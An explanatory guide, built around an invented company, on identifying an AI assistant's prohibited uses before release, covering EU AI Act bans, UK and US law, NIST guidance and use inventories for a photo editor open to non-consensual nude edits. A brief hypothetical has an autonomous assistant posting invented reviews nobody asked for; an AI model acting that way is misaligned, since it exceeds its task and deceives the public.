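# Identifying the prohibited uses of an AI model before release, including the generation of illegal content

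## What a prohibited use is and who has to identify it

A prohibited use of an AI model is one that the law, the developer's own rules, or both forbid. Developers try to identify these uses before release because afterwards people they don't know can use the model, and they can't take back an image that someone has already shared around a school.

In photo editing, permitted and prohibited uses can depend on the same ability. A model replaces the background of a holiday picture by generating new pixels that fit the ones it keeps, and it can replace a stranger's coat with invented bare skin in the same way. No separate piece of code handles undressing, so the developer can't just delete it. The developer can drop the editing feature, train the model to refuse certain instructions, check pictures before the user sees them, limit who gets access, or write a rule and ban the people who break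 it. It has to choose among these options before release, usually without knowing how many people will try to use the feature to undress someone.

Marlpit, an invented company, is about to release an assistant that writes text and edits photographs. Consumers will use it through an app, and other companies will use it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the assistant and get results back. Marlpit wants to launch in the EU, the UK, the US and China.

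### Models, systems and the people around them

Marlpit has trained a model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions of "model" and "system", and found the definitions vaguest about where a model ends and a system begins. The paper defines a model as a set of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with an architecture (the way those numbers combine to turn an input into an output). It defines a system as the model plus other components, including an interface. *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, similarly says that a model becomes a system once somebody adds parts such as a user interface. Marlpit's app is therefore a system, because it combines the model with a text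 box, filters on inputs and outputs, and standing instructions that the model receives before every request.

The distinction between a model and the system built around it can decide who is held responsible. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. As Sun and colleagues report the case, the court put the fault with the system's developer, not the underlying model, because system-level components had elicited the obscene output. Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, used the same distinction to defend itself when regulators objected to its system on privacy grounds, arguing that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database. Clearview went on operating in most of the US but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, though Sun and colleagues attribute that split mainly to differences in privacy law.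 Marlpit can learn little about the app from testing the model alone, because a model that refuses a request in the laboratory may grant it once the app has added other instructions.

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the AI Act's definitions, also defines the parties involved. A "provider" develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, for money or free. The plainer word is developer, and Marlpit is one. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or product, such as an estate agency that tidies its listings with Marlpit's editor. A dating service that builds Marlpit's model into its own app and sells it under its own name is a deployer in this everyday sense, but the Act also treats it as a provider, with a provider's duties.

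A user is anyone who types an instruction. Some users are employees of deployers, but many are private people at home, and the Act's definition of deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. A man who uses AI for himself to turn a photograph of his neighbour into a nude image is not a deployer, so the Act's ban on deployers using AI in this way doesn't apply to him. National criminal law has to cover such cases.

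Editing photographs is a capability, while a use also involves a person, a purpose and a setting. An estate agent brightening a kitchen for a listing is one use, and a schoolboy making a fake nude of a classmate to humiliate her is another. Two legal terms classify uses by how far the developer should have foreseen them. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, the intended purpose is what the developer says the system is for, in sales material and technical documentation as well as in the instructions. An advertisement can therefore change a product's legal position even if its code stays the same. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose which ordinary human behaviour, or interaction with other systems, makes predictable. Undressing strangers in photographs now clearly qualifies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, cites the widespread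 use of tools that do this as a reason for acting against them.

### Where a prohibition comes from

A ban on a use can come from the law, from the developer's policy, or from a contract or licence. The law binds everyone within its jurisdiction, whereas a use policy binds only the people who accept it. Klyman's survey of 30 developers, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, describes how companies make these policies binding by writing them into the terms of service or the model's licence. A policy can also forbid lawful uses. Several of the developers banned political campaigning with their models, for example, while Google and Meta did not.

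Contracts and licences can also add bans that have little to do with harm. The Technology Innovation Institute, a laboratory in the United Arab Emirates, released its model Falcon 180B under a licence that forbids anyone to host the model behind an API. If Marlpit had built its text assistant on Falcon, it would have breached the licence on launch day, even if no user had done anything wrong. Private contracts can also loosen rules. Klyman points out that a weapons manufacturer might negotiate permission for something the developer's public policy forbids, which would give regulators and the public who read the policy a false picture.

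All these sources can ban the same use, and they will often all ban undressing strangers. Recording them separately is still useful, at least because they change in different ways. Marlpit can drop one of its own rules in an afternoon, but it can change a contract only if the other side agrees, and it can't change the law. A rule in the policy also doesn't satisfy a legal duty. A company that forbids undressing in its terms but ships an editor that does it on request may well be taken to court.

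### Crimes, regulatory breaches and civil wrongs

"Illegal" is a loose word, and for this work it helps to split it up by who brings the case.

The state prosecutes crimes, and the penalty can be prison. Many crimes also depend on what the accused intended or believed. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, creating a fake intimate image of an adult is an offence in English law if the creator acts intentionally, without the person's consent and without a reasonable belief in that consent. Requesting such an image is a separate crime, and both are crimes by the user. Since 29 June 2026, under the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it has also been a crime to make or supply a tool for creating such images, so companies like Marlpit now risk prosecution too.

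When a company breaches a regulation, the supervising authority usually fines it. The maximum fine for practices banned by Article 5 of the AI Act is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A company can commit a breach just by putting a system on the market, before anyone has misused it.

In a civil case, the injured person sues for compensation or for an order to stop. Defamation (a false statement that damages somebody's reputation) and copyright infringement are the obvious risks for an assistant that writes and draws. Suppose Marlpit's assistant falsely writes that a named dentist lost her licence for fraud, and a user posts it. The dentist may sue the user, and she may well try to sue Marlpit. Some countries also treat defamation as a crime, and serious copyright infringement can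 be one too, so whether an act is a civil or criminal matter depends on the law that applies in each place.

The European Union's 2026 regulation leaves criminal prosecution and individuals' own remedies in place alongside the new bans, subject to the rule against punishing the same conduct twice. Marlpit may therefore need to record a crime by the user, a breach by Marlpit itself and a claim by the woman pictured, all for a single photograph altered to undress her.

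### Why a general-purpose model is harder to assess

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives two worked examples, one of which is a model that detects whether a face in a photograph is smiling. A team could list everything people might use that model for in an afternoon, including unpleasant uses such as an employer grading shop staff on their smiles. A general-purpose model, as the AI Act defines it, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and fits into many different products. Klyman writes that such models can in principle generate any type of content. Because nobody can list every use of such a model, Marlpit's list will always be a sample, and what matters is whether it includes the worst uses.

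A narrow purpose doesn't make a model harmless, though. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, researchers and civil-society groups, sorts models by capability in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. It puts voice imitation in the same class as general chatbots, and music generators in a lower one. One of its criteria is whether people have trouble distinguishing the output from reality. By that criterion, Marlpit's photo editor would belong in the higher class even if the assistant produced no text.

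Even a perfect list would not be enough, because the same output can be lawful or criminal depending on who asks for it, why and where. Suppose the editor produces a realistic nude picture of a recognisable woman. If she gave explicit consent, the EU's ban does not apply, and the regulation also leaves room for medical uses such as anatomical simulations. If her former partner asked for the same picture, knowing that she would never agree, he has committed a crime in England. For text, the country often matters most, because a slogan that is ordinary political speech in one of Marlpit's four markets can be an offence in another.

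A filter that checks only the finished image can't separate these cases, because they depend on facts the image doesn't show. Marlpit could ask for proof of consent, but that is slow and people can fake it. It could let doubtful requests through and act on complaints, but by then the picture would already exist. Or it could refuse every nude edit of a real person and accept some over-refusal, which means refusing lawful requests because they resemble prohibited ones. For nude edits, blanket refusal looks right, because few people have a lawful need for a general assistant to make them and the misuse is so bad. It is much harder to justify for text. For example, very few of the people who ask what dose of a drug is lethal are poisoners, and refusing them all would also block nurses and crime novelists.

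### From warning labels to statutes

Written limits on the use of models were much milder at first. In January 2019, Mitchell and colleagues presented a paper proposing that every model come with a model card, a record of a page or two with a heading for "out-of-scope uses". They took that heading from warning labels on food and toys, and one of their examples was a technical limit, "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). Model cards later came to cover misuse too. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) reports 82 instances of malicious use and misuse in model cards, almost as many as the 87 of out-of-scope uses, and the template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) places "potential misuse cases" under "out-of-scope uses". Model cards are not enforceable contracts, as Klyman notes, but use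 policies can be. By 2023, all ten leading developers in a Stanford index had published their restrictions. That year, China required providers of generative AI services to act against users who broke the law. In the summer of 2026, the UK and the EU went further, with laws aimed at whoever makes or releases the tool.

### Who does the work, and in what order

The developer has to identify prohibited uses, partly because nobody else can do so before release. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that under the Commission's guidelines, providers are responsible for not releasing a system that people are "reasonably likely" to use for a banned practice. The Commission expects providers, including those of general-purpose systems, to anticipate uses, build in safeguards and exclude the banned practices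 in their terms. *Prohibited practices*, by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the guidelines as non-binding and adds that Article 5 calls for a case-by-case assessment.

Under British law, a company charged over a tool for making fake intimate images has a defence if it can prove that it took all reasonable steps to prevent that use. A company that wrote nothing down before release would struggle to prove this. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, directors and managers who consented to the offence or connived at it are guilty along with the company, so senior management cannot leave identifying prohibited uses to a junior lawyer.

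The offence comes with no list of reasonable steps. Partnership on AI gets closer to one. Its baseline practices include evaluating foreseeable unintended uses alongside intended ones, using reviewers from several disciplines where a use is sensitive, and setting guidelines for when a model should not go out at all. In working order, Marlpit's task has five steps:

1. List the uses. Staff write a use inventory, with one row for each use the model could serve. "Change the background" gets a row, and so does "remove the clothes from a photograph of a real person".
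2. Classify each row. Lawyers record, for each of the four markets, whether the law forbids the use, what kind of wrong it is, and whether the user, the deployer or Marlpit commits it.
3. Write the use policy. Marlpit decides what to forbid beyond what the law already does, and puts the rules into words that customers can follow.
4. Test the model and the app. Testers try to get past the safeguards, and they also check how many lawful requests the safeguards block. Where producing the forbidden material would itself be a crime, they need a surrogate test, one that estimates what the model could do without making any.
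5. Hold the release review. People with the authority to say no look at the results and decide whether the assistant goes out, and on what conditions.

In practice the steps overlap. A tester who discovers that the prompt "make this look like a summer photo" sometimes removes a subject's clothes adds this to the inventory and sends it back to the lawyers. Marlpit keeps its model on its own servers, so it can still correct such a mistake after launch, although the correction won't affect pictures that users have already made. A developer that publishes its model for download has much less room for error because, as Partnership on AI warns, it effectively can't shut down the systems that other people build with the model.

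## Listing the uses a model could be put to

Marlpit starts with its use inventory, a step developers often neglect. *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 32,000 model cards in which most developers described how they had trained the model, but only 17% to 23% filled in the sections on intended uses and on risks and limitations. One developer interviewed for the paper said that most people treated risk as "more of an afterthought".

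It's better to start with what the model can do, which the team can check, and then consider who might use it and whom they might hurt. A team that starts by asking what could go wrong will probably list whatever has been in the news recently.

### From capabilities to uses

Each capability on the list should be narrow enough to test. "Edits photographs" is too broad, because it covers both brightening a picture of a kitchen and making a stranger appear naked. Marlpit's final list has six capabilities: writing new text, rewriting or translating text, answering questions, changing the background or objects in a photograph, changing the lettering in a photograph, and changing a person's clothes, body or face in a photograph.

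The list should include abilities that Marlpit has no plan to sell, and some that it hasn't discovered yet. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of voluntary guidelines from the US standards institute, recommends studying "proxy models", similar models already in use, to find out how often people misuse them and how well their safeguards hold up. If people have used other photo editors to make fake nude images of strangers, Marlpit needs a row for that use even if its own testers have never tried it.

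Staff then pair each capability with each kind of user. Marlpit picks five kinds: adults using the assistant privately, under-18s, employees of business customers, outside programmers, and people who set out to defraud or hurt somebody. People can get access in four ways: the app without an account, the app with an account, the API, and another company's product built on the API. The type of access matters because safeguards differ. The filters in Marlpit's app don't cover API customers unless Marlpit also builds them into the API. Publishing the model for download would add a fifth type of access, with the weakest safeguards.

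Six capabilities, five user groups and four ways of access give 120 combinations. A single combination can cover very different uses. "Under-18, app with an account, changes a person" covers both a girl trying out a haircut on her own picture and a boy editing a classmate's picture to remove the clothes. For each combination, staff therefore write down what such a user would ordinarily want and the worst thing they might plausibly do.

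How bad a use is also depends on who else it affects, which country it happens in, and how much the assistant does without anyone approving each step. Marlpit records these factors as columns because including them in the combinations would create too many to manage. Four countries would raise the number from 120 to 480, and two levels of autonomy would double that to 960.

The autonomy column is easy to forget because people usually picture misuse as a malicious person typing a harmful request. Suppose an API customer connects the assistant to a mailbox and a social-media account and tells it to find more clients. The assistant might then post invented reviews that nobody asked for. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions" (SI, for "super intelligence", is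 the US administration's new term for AI). An inventory that covers only malicious users would miss the last two. The user may also be another program. In ITIF's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, urged the US government to address systems of several agents, where misuse can cascade from one agent to the next.

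### What goes in a row

Herdel and colleagues describe each use with five fields taken from Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis: domain, purpose, capability, user and subject (the person the use directly affects). In one of their examples, a school uses face recognition to track attendance, so the school is the user and the students are the subjects. Separating the user from the subject is the most useful part of the scheme for Marlpit, because the person in a photograph is often not the one editing it.

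Five fields are too few to describe misuse, though. For that, NIST recommends a "threat profile", which names the people who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they'd have to complete, how much the model helps with each task, and the resulting harm. Writing out the chain shows where a safeguard could work. Someone running an invoice scam needs a convincing letter, a list of victims and a bank account to receive the money, and Marlpit's assistant supplies only the letter.

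A combined row for one of Marlpit's worst uses might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | A pupil removes a classmate's clothes in a photograph |
| Capability | Changing a person's clothes, body or face |
| User and aim | Under-18, wants to humiliate her |
| Access | App with an account |
| Person affected | The classmate, who isn't a user and may not know |
| Setting and countries | School, all four markets |
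| Chain of tasks | Copy her picture from social media, edit it, post it in a group chat; the model helps only with the edit |
| Steps without approval | None |
| Relation to intended purpose | Reasonably foreseeable misuse |
| Evidence | Reports about other photo editors |
| Severity and likelihood | 5 out of 5, and 1 out of 5 (uncertain) |
| Legal status | For the lawyers to complete, market by market |
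| Owner | The employee who keeps the row up to date |

### Intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse

One column in that table depends on two definitions in Article 3 of the EU AI Act. The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation, including the setting and conditions of use. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is predictable use outside that purpose, including through interaction with other systems.

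Suppose Marlpit's marketing team drafts the slogan "Restyle anyone in any photo". Promotional statements help define the intended purpose, so the word "anyone" arguably makes editing photos of strangers part of it. Narrower advertising can't shorten the list by much. Changing the slogan to "Restyle your own photos" would move this use from intended purpose to foreseeable misuse, but its row would stay in the inventory because people will obviously go on editing pictures of strangers.

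A regulator could well treat a sample prompt inside the app as a statement about what the app is for, even though Article 3 doesn't mention buttons or menus. Interface design also changes what people are likely to do. A one-tap "beachwear" preset that works on any uploaded picture puts users one request away from a nude. If the editor accepted only pictures taken live with the phone's camera, it would be harder to use on a stranger's holiday photos. Marlpit should also expect interaction with other systems, such as a browser extension, written by an outside programmer, that sends any picture on a web page to Marlpit's API.

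White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticises the definition of misuse for not explaining whether the provider, the deployer or a third party determines the intention behind the intended purpose. This seems partly unfair, since the definition of intended purpose names the provider. The criticism is stronger when a customer changes the purpose. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, its AI assistant, but a company's employee screens CVs with it anyway. That company has changed the intended purpose and may itself become the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that entails. A lawyer quoted in the article calls the rule a "massive time bomb", although the EU's 2026 amendments postpone the obligations for high-risk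 systems, as Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026) notes. Marlpit still needs a row for CV screening, because its assistant can do it and some customer will try.

### Taxonomies, incidents and NIST's guidance

The grid of combinations produces many rows, but staff can only fill it with uses they think of. Published sources help them find uses they missed.

The quickest source is a risk taxonomy, an organised list of kinds of harm. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an online summary, sets out the 12 risks in NIST's July 2024 profile for generative AI, including information about chemical and other weapons, obscene or degrading content, breaches of intellectual property and damage to data privacy. Other taxonomies, such as AIR 2024, are far more detailed. A heading like "obscene content" can't serve as a row because it doesn't specify a user or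 a victim. Taxonomies work better at the end, when staff can check that each heading has at least one row. NIST's profile, as quoted in the Secure Controls Framework, also recommends asking affected communities which uses are unacceptable. For Marlpit, that could mean phoning a few head teachers and a helpline for victims of image abuse.

Incident databases collect reports of harm that AI systems have already caused, so nobody can dismiss the uses they record as far-fetched. But they contain only what someone noticed and reported. A woman who never learns that a colleague has made a fake nude of her won't appear in one. Misuses of new capabilities are also missing at first, because nobody has had time to attempt them.

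NIST has also published a broader, voluntary procedure, the AI Risk Management Framework. It has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and the map function covers the groundwork for an inventory. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the map function into 18 subcategories. Under Map 1.1, organisations document intended purposes, potentially beneficial uses, the types of user, the laws that apply and the settings where people will use the system. Under Map 5.1, they document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, based on data such as past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. After mapping, the organisation should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

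NIST's *Map*, a companion page of suggested actions, says organisations "should expect broadly deployed AI tools to be reused, repurposed, and potentially misused", whatever the organisations intend. It recommends reviewing "off-label" uses, a term from medicine for prescribing a drug for an unapproved purpose. It adds that an organisation may decide not to release a system if mapping the risks is prohibitively difficult. That advice is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because nobody can map all of its uses.

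NIST (2026) announced a draft of version 2.0 of the framework on 9 December 2026, under the name SI Risk Management Framework, and is taking comments until 8 February 2027. *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026) reports that the draft keeps the four functions and all 72 subcategories. The draft also pays more attention to generative and agentic AI. Marlpit can safely build on version 1.0 because the draft is backward-compatible.

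NIST's guidelines on misuse (AI 800-1) are narrower and more helpful for the rows that list the worst uses. They cover deliberate harm to public safety or national security, and explicitly include CSAM and non-consensual intimate images of real people. They leave out accidents and many smaller, specialised models. The second public draft, from January 2025, appears to be the latest version. Comments closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists NIST as still processing them.

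NIST wants developers to write threat profiles before they train a model. Marlpit has missed that point but can still use the method. A single capability may need several profiles. NIST's example is finding software flaws automatically, which a criminal gang and a government would exploit differently. The developer then estimates the likelihood and impact for each profile, counting only the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools.

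The marginal-risk test makes sense for weapons but could mislead Marlpit about photographs. A boy who wouldn't go looking for an undressing app may try the editor already on his phone. A product manager might overlook this risk and argue that one more editor adds nothing because undressing apps already exist. NIST's advice allows for this risk because it also includes checking whether a model makes the harm cheaper, more frequent or larger in scale.

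### What studies of real usage show, and what they miss

Developers with a product on the market can look at how people use it. Marlpit can't do this yet, but two larger companies have published what they found.

OpenAI's study of ChatGPT covered about 1.1 million messages from May 2024 to June 2025, according to a summary by Empirical Economics of AI. A model sorted the messages into categories so that the researchers never had to read them. A co-author explained on the blog Forklightning that it was hard to choose between classifying single messages and whole conversations, because single messages often lack context and some people keep one conversation going across many topics. The researchers classified single messages and gave the model the ten before each one as context. They checked the classifications against human judgments of messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations.

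Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that almost 80% of conversations fell under practical guidance, information seeking or writing, and that use outside work rose from 53% in 2024 to 73% in 2025. This rise suggests that most of Marlpit's users will be private individuals with no employer supervising their use.

However, the study is nearly useless for finding prohibited uses. It classes both a condolence letter and a blackmail letter as writing. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* notes that the study also excludes business and education accounts, logged-out users and under-18s, so the pupil with the classmate's photograph would never show up in this kind of data.

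Rare uses are also easy to miss in a random sample of messages. By July 2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day. If one message in a million served some terrible purpose, that would be 2,600 a day. A random sample of 1.1 million messages would contain about one of them on average, and would have a one-in-three chance of containing none.

*Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system that finds patterns in the conversations themselves, so it can identify uses that nobody had a category for. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from the system's output, explains how it works. A language model first writes a short phrase about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar conversations, and a model summarises each group. The system deletes groups with too few conversations or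 users, and another model scores the remaining summaries from 1 to 5 for privacy.

Deleting small groups protects people's privacy, but it also hides rare uses. *CLIOPATRA* gives the example of deleting groups of fewer than 50 conversations. In a sample of a million conversations, a use that occurs once in every 25,000 would form a group of 40 and be deleted. Marlpit can use such studies to check that its list covers the ordinary uses and to judge how many lawful requests a strict filter would block. It shouldn't remove a harmful use from the list just because the studies don't show it.

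### Asking a language model to imagine uses

A language model can fill in a grid of combinations faster than a committee can. Herdel and colleagues used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, to list uses of face recognition. They gave it 46 domains, such as education and social media, to stop it from repeating the best-known uses. GPT-4 produced 138 uses and marked eight of them as unlikely, including tracking people's carbon footprints by their faces.

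The researchers recruited 12 AI developers and 13 compliance experts to judge the list. The judges found all 130 remaining uses realistic by majority vote. The developers said that more than half of the uses rarely came up in their work. The researchers also compared the list with 75 uses collected from 97 academic articles. GPT-4 had listed 72 of them, or 96%.

This is a good result, but one of the three uses it missed was smart glasses that show the wearer the name and social-media activity of anyone they look at, which may be the most alarming use of face recognition for an ordinary person. The 96% is also generous, since the researchers counted loose matches and acknowledge that full coverage is practically unattainable. Academic articles are an odd benchmark for misuse, because stalkers don't publish articles about what they do. The instructions may have made this worse by telling GPT-4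 to label uses without value or practicality as unlikely, which favors uses that sound useful when the aim is to find abuse.

GPT-4 also sorted the uses by risk under the AI Act, putting 10 in the prohibited class, 66 in the high-risk class and 62 in the lowest. The compliance experts' majority verdict matched GPT-4's 94.5% of the time, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they saw its answer and reasoning before giving their own. Herdel and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have defaulted to GPT-4's label. The experts also agreed with one another only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The developers, who didn't see the labels, rated most uses as only slightly to moderately risky for society, although GPT-4 had put more than half in the two most serious classes. Marlpit should therefore have people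 rate each row before they see the model's rating, and it shouldn't leave the rating to engineers alone.

Other tools concentrate on harms. According to *RiskLens* (2026), AHA! generates examples of how an AI system's failures could hurt different groups of people. *Farsight* (2024), a tool for people building an application on a language model, retrieves reports of past incidents that resemble their prompt, then helps them work out possible uses, the people involved, and the harms that could result. Before trying it, most participants in the study imagined harms by asking how the system might fail. Afterwards they thought more about people who weren't users, and about harms that lead to further harms. A simpler version, which showed only one directly involved person for each use, did less to make participants think about people who weren't users. So the "person affected" column seems useful,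 as long as staff list more than the obvious person.

*ECHO* (2025) comes closest to Marlpit's grid. A language model lists the people with a stake in some domain, and the software pairs each of them with every type of AI bias and writes a short fictional scenario for each pair. Human and AI judges then pick the likely harms from a fixed list. This exhaustive pairing prevents a team from skipping the dull combinations. But the method can find only harms that arise from its pairs of people and biases, so it has no obvious place for a blackmailer using an unbiased photo editor.

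A newer model would probably miss fewer uses than GPT-4 did. Marlpit could give a newer model the 120 combinations and ask for ordinary and harmful uses separately. But staff should write their own list first, or they'll just be reviewing the model's.

### Cutting 120 combinations to a list people can review

Marlpit first removes combinations that are technically impossible. The app doesn't allow photo editing without an account, which rules out three capabilities for five user groups, or 15 combinations, and leaves 105. Marlpit has to keep combinations that the terms of service merely forbid, because people break terms of service.

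Next, staff merge combinations only where the same kind of person would get hurt in the same way and the same safeguard would help. They merge writing and rewriting text into one capability because a fraudster can get the same scam letter from either. For most capabilities, they can also merge access through a paid app account with access through an API key, since Marlpit can ban the holder of either. They keep access without an account separate because Marlpit can't ban someone who has no account, and they keep access through another company's product separate because only that company knows who the user is.

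| Capability | Possible combinations | User groups kept apart | Ways of access kept apart | Left after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write, rewrite or translate text | 40 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Answer questions | 20 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Change background or objects | 15 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Change lettering | 15 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Change a person | 15 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Total | 105 | | | 39 |

Marlpit leaves the last capability unmerged because mistakes there would be the most serious. For each of the 39 combinations, staff write one ordinary use and one harmful use, which makes 78 rows. If 18 of these repeat others and a panel of reviewers spends 15 minutes on each of the remaining 60, the review takes 15 hours. Reviewing 20 rows would take five hours, which is about as much as busy people will do properly.

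To choose the 20, Marlpit has to rank them. NIST recommends estimating both likelihood and impact, and many teams would score each from 1 to 5 and multiply. Here is how four of the rows might come out:

| Use | Likelihood | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the total on a receipt to cheat an employer | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Write a fake restaurant review | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Brighten a kitchen for a property listing | 5 | 1 | 5 |
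| Undress a classmate in a school photograph | 1 | 5 | 5 |

If the panel reviews only rows that score 6 or more, it will discuss restaurant reviews but not the classmate. Multiplying the scores gives a rare catastrophe the same weight as a constant triviality. It also makes it easy to mistake "rare" for "never". If users make ten million edits a month and one in 100,000 is of this kind, that is 100 such pictures a month. Marlpit should send every row with a severity of 5 to the panel and use the multiplied score only to fill the remaining places. Somebody who didn't do the scoring should also read the 40 rows left out, which takes about an hour.

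If staff merge one use into another before scoring, it never gets its own score. Suppose someone tidying the spreadsheet decides that all five user groups change people's clothes for the same reason, to see how an outfit looks. The 15 combinations shrink to three, the entry under "person affected" becomes "the user", and the severity score drops to 2. The inventory no longer mentions a child, so nobody asks the lawyers whether the picture would be CSAM or the testers whether the editor would make it.

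## Deciding whether the law prohibits a use

The inventory still has an empty column for legal status. Marlpit's lawyers can't fill it by asking whether a use is "legal", because the answer may differ between France and Texas, or between an employer who types a request and the company that built the assistant. They do better to ask five narrower questions about every row:

1. Which countries' laws apply?
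2. What does the law forbid: a kind of content, an act, a business practice, or supplying the tool?
3. Whom does the ban bind?
4. What must that person have intended, known or been able to foresee?
5. Does an exception or a defence apply?

### Answering the five questions

The location of Marlpit's office does little to determine which laws apply. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that the AI Act covers a developer outside the EU if it puts a system on the EU market or if people use the system's output in the EU. Offering access through an API counts as putting it on the market. Even if Marlpit blocked European phones, the Act would still apply if an American customer with a Paris branch sent the results there. The US needs more than one column because states have their own laws. The Texas Legislature's *Texas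 Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, for example, applies to anyone who advertises or does business in Texas, and to anyone whose product Texans use.

The second question helps Marlpit decide where a safeguard could work. Some laws forbid content, such as CSAM, which a filter on the assistant's output can look for. Others forbid an act, such as sending a demand for payment to a company that owes nothing. The letter is lawful until somebody sends it, and a filter cannot distinguish it from a genuine demand. Whether a ban on a practice applies, such as a ban on monitoring employees' moods, depends on how an organisation uses the output. A ban on supplying a tool, such as the new English offence for software that makes fake intimate images, can apply to Marlpit before anyone uses the tool.

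A ban may also bind several parties to different degrees. Under the guidelines, an employer who uses AI in a way that Article 5 forbids breaks the law even if the developer's terms ruled out that use and nobody could have foreseen it. Developers have to prevent only the prohibited uses they can reasonably foresee. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, but the European Commission doesn't accept that criminal activity can be purely personal. It would therefore apparently treat the man who makes a nude image of his neighbour for himself as a deployer where that is a crime.

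Lawyers distinguish several states of mind. Purpose means wanting a result. Knowledge means being aware that the result will happen, or that a particular customer is planning it. Foreseeability is a weaker test, which a developer can fail if a sensible company would have expected the misuse, even if the developer neither wanted it nor knew about it. Some bans require none of these and depend only on the effect.

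Shortening the inventory because each row is evidence that Marlpit foresaw that use would be a mistake. The foreseeability test also covers uses Marlpit should have foreseen, and anyone can look up what people have done with other photo editors.

Exceptions are often narrower than they look. The AI Act doesn't apply to research and testing before release, so Marlpit has room to experiment, but this exemption ends when testing moves into real-world conditions. In the guidelines' example, a city that tests face recognition in the street during carnival has to comply even though everyone it identifies is a volunteer. The exemption for military and national-security systems covers only systems used exclusively for those purposes. The exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover those that fall under Article 5.

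### Four verdicts

The answers lead to one of four verdicts. "Prohibited" here means prohibited by law, since Marlpit hasn't written its own rules yet.

| Verdict | When it applies | What Marlpit does |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | The law forbids the use, and it has no lawful version that Marlpit could offer | Blocks it and never advertises it |
| Prohibited unless safeguarded | The use is lawful only in some settings, or Marlpit's liability depends on its precautions | Releases it only with the safeguards named in the row |
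| Lawful but restricted by choice | No law forbids it, but Marlpit doesn't want to offer it, or not to everyone | Limits it in the use policy |
| Lawful | No law forbids it and Marlpit has no objection | Allows it, and checks that safeguards don't block it |

Each market gets its own verdict. If the verdicts differ, Marlpit can apply the strictest one everywhere or run different versions of the product. Running different versions takes more work and fails whenever output crosses a border. If a row gets two verdicts within the same market, it probably contains two uses and staff should split it. If the lawyers can't choose a verdict because they lack a fact, they should record the stricter one and note which fact is missing, so that somebody can find it.

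### The practices banned by Article 5

Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It originally banned eight practices, and the EU's 2026 regulation added two more bans, covering CSAM and sexual images made without consent. Most of the original eight have little relevance to a tool that edits holiday photographs, but a general assistant can come close to nearly all of them.

| Practice | What brings a system under the ban | How it could reach Marlpit |
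|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm | A customer's sales chatbot, or Marlpit's own assistant |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Distorting behaviour through someone's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same risk of harm | A lender's chatbot aimed at people in debt |
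| Social scoring | Scoring people on behaviour or personal traits, then treating them badly in an unrelated context or out of proportion | A welfare office that uploads claimants' files |
| Predicting crime | Assessing the risk that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality | A security firm that asks which guards will steal |
| Scraping faces | Building a face-recognition database from untargeted collection of pictures | A programmer who wants help with the scraper |
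| Reading emotions | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | An employer who uploads pictures of staff |
| Sorting by biometrics | Using biometric data to infer race, politics, union membership, religion or sexuality | A landlord who asks about an applicant's religion from a portrait |
| Live identification | Police use of real-time remote identification in public places, outside narrow exceptions | Unlikely, since the assistant can't match faces in live video |

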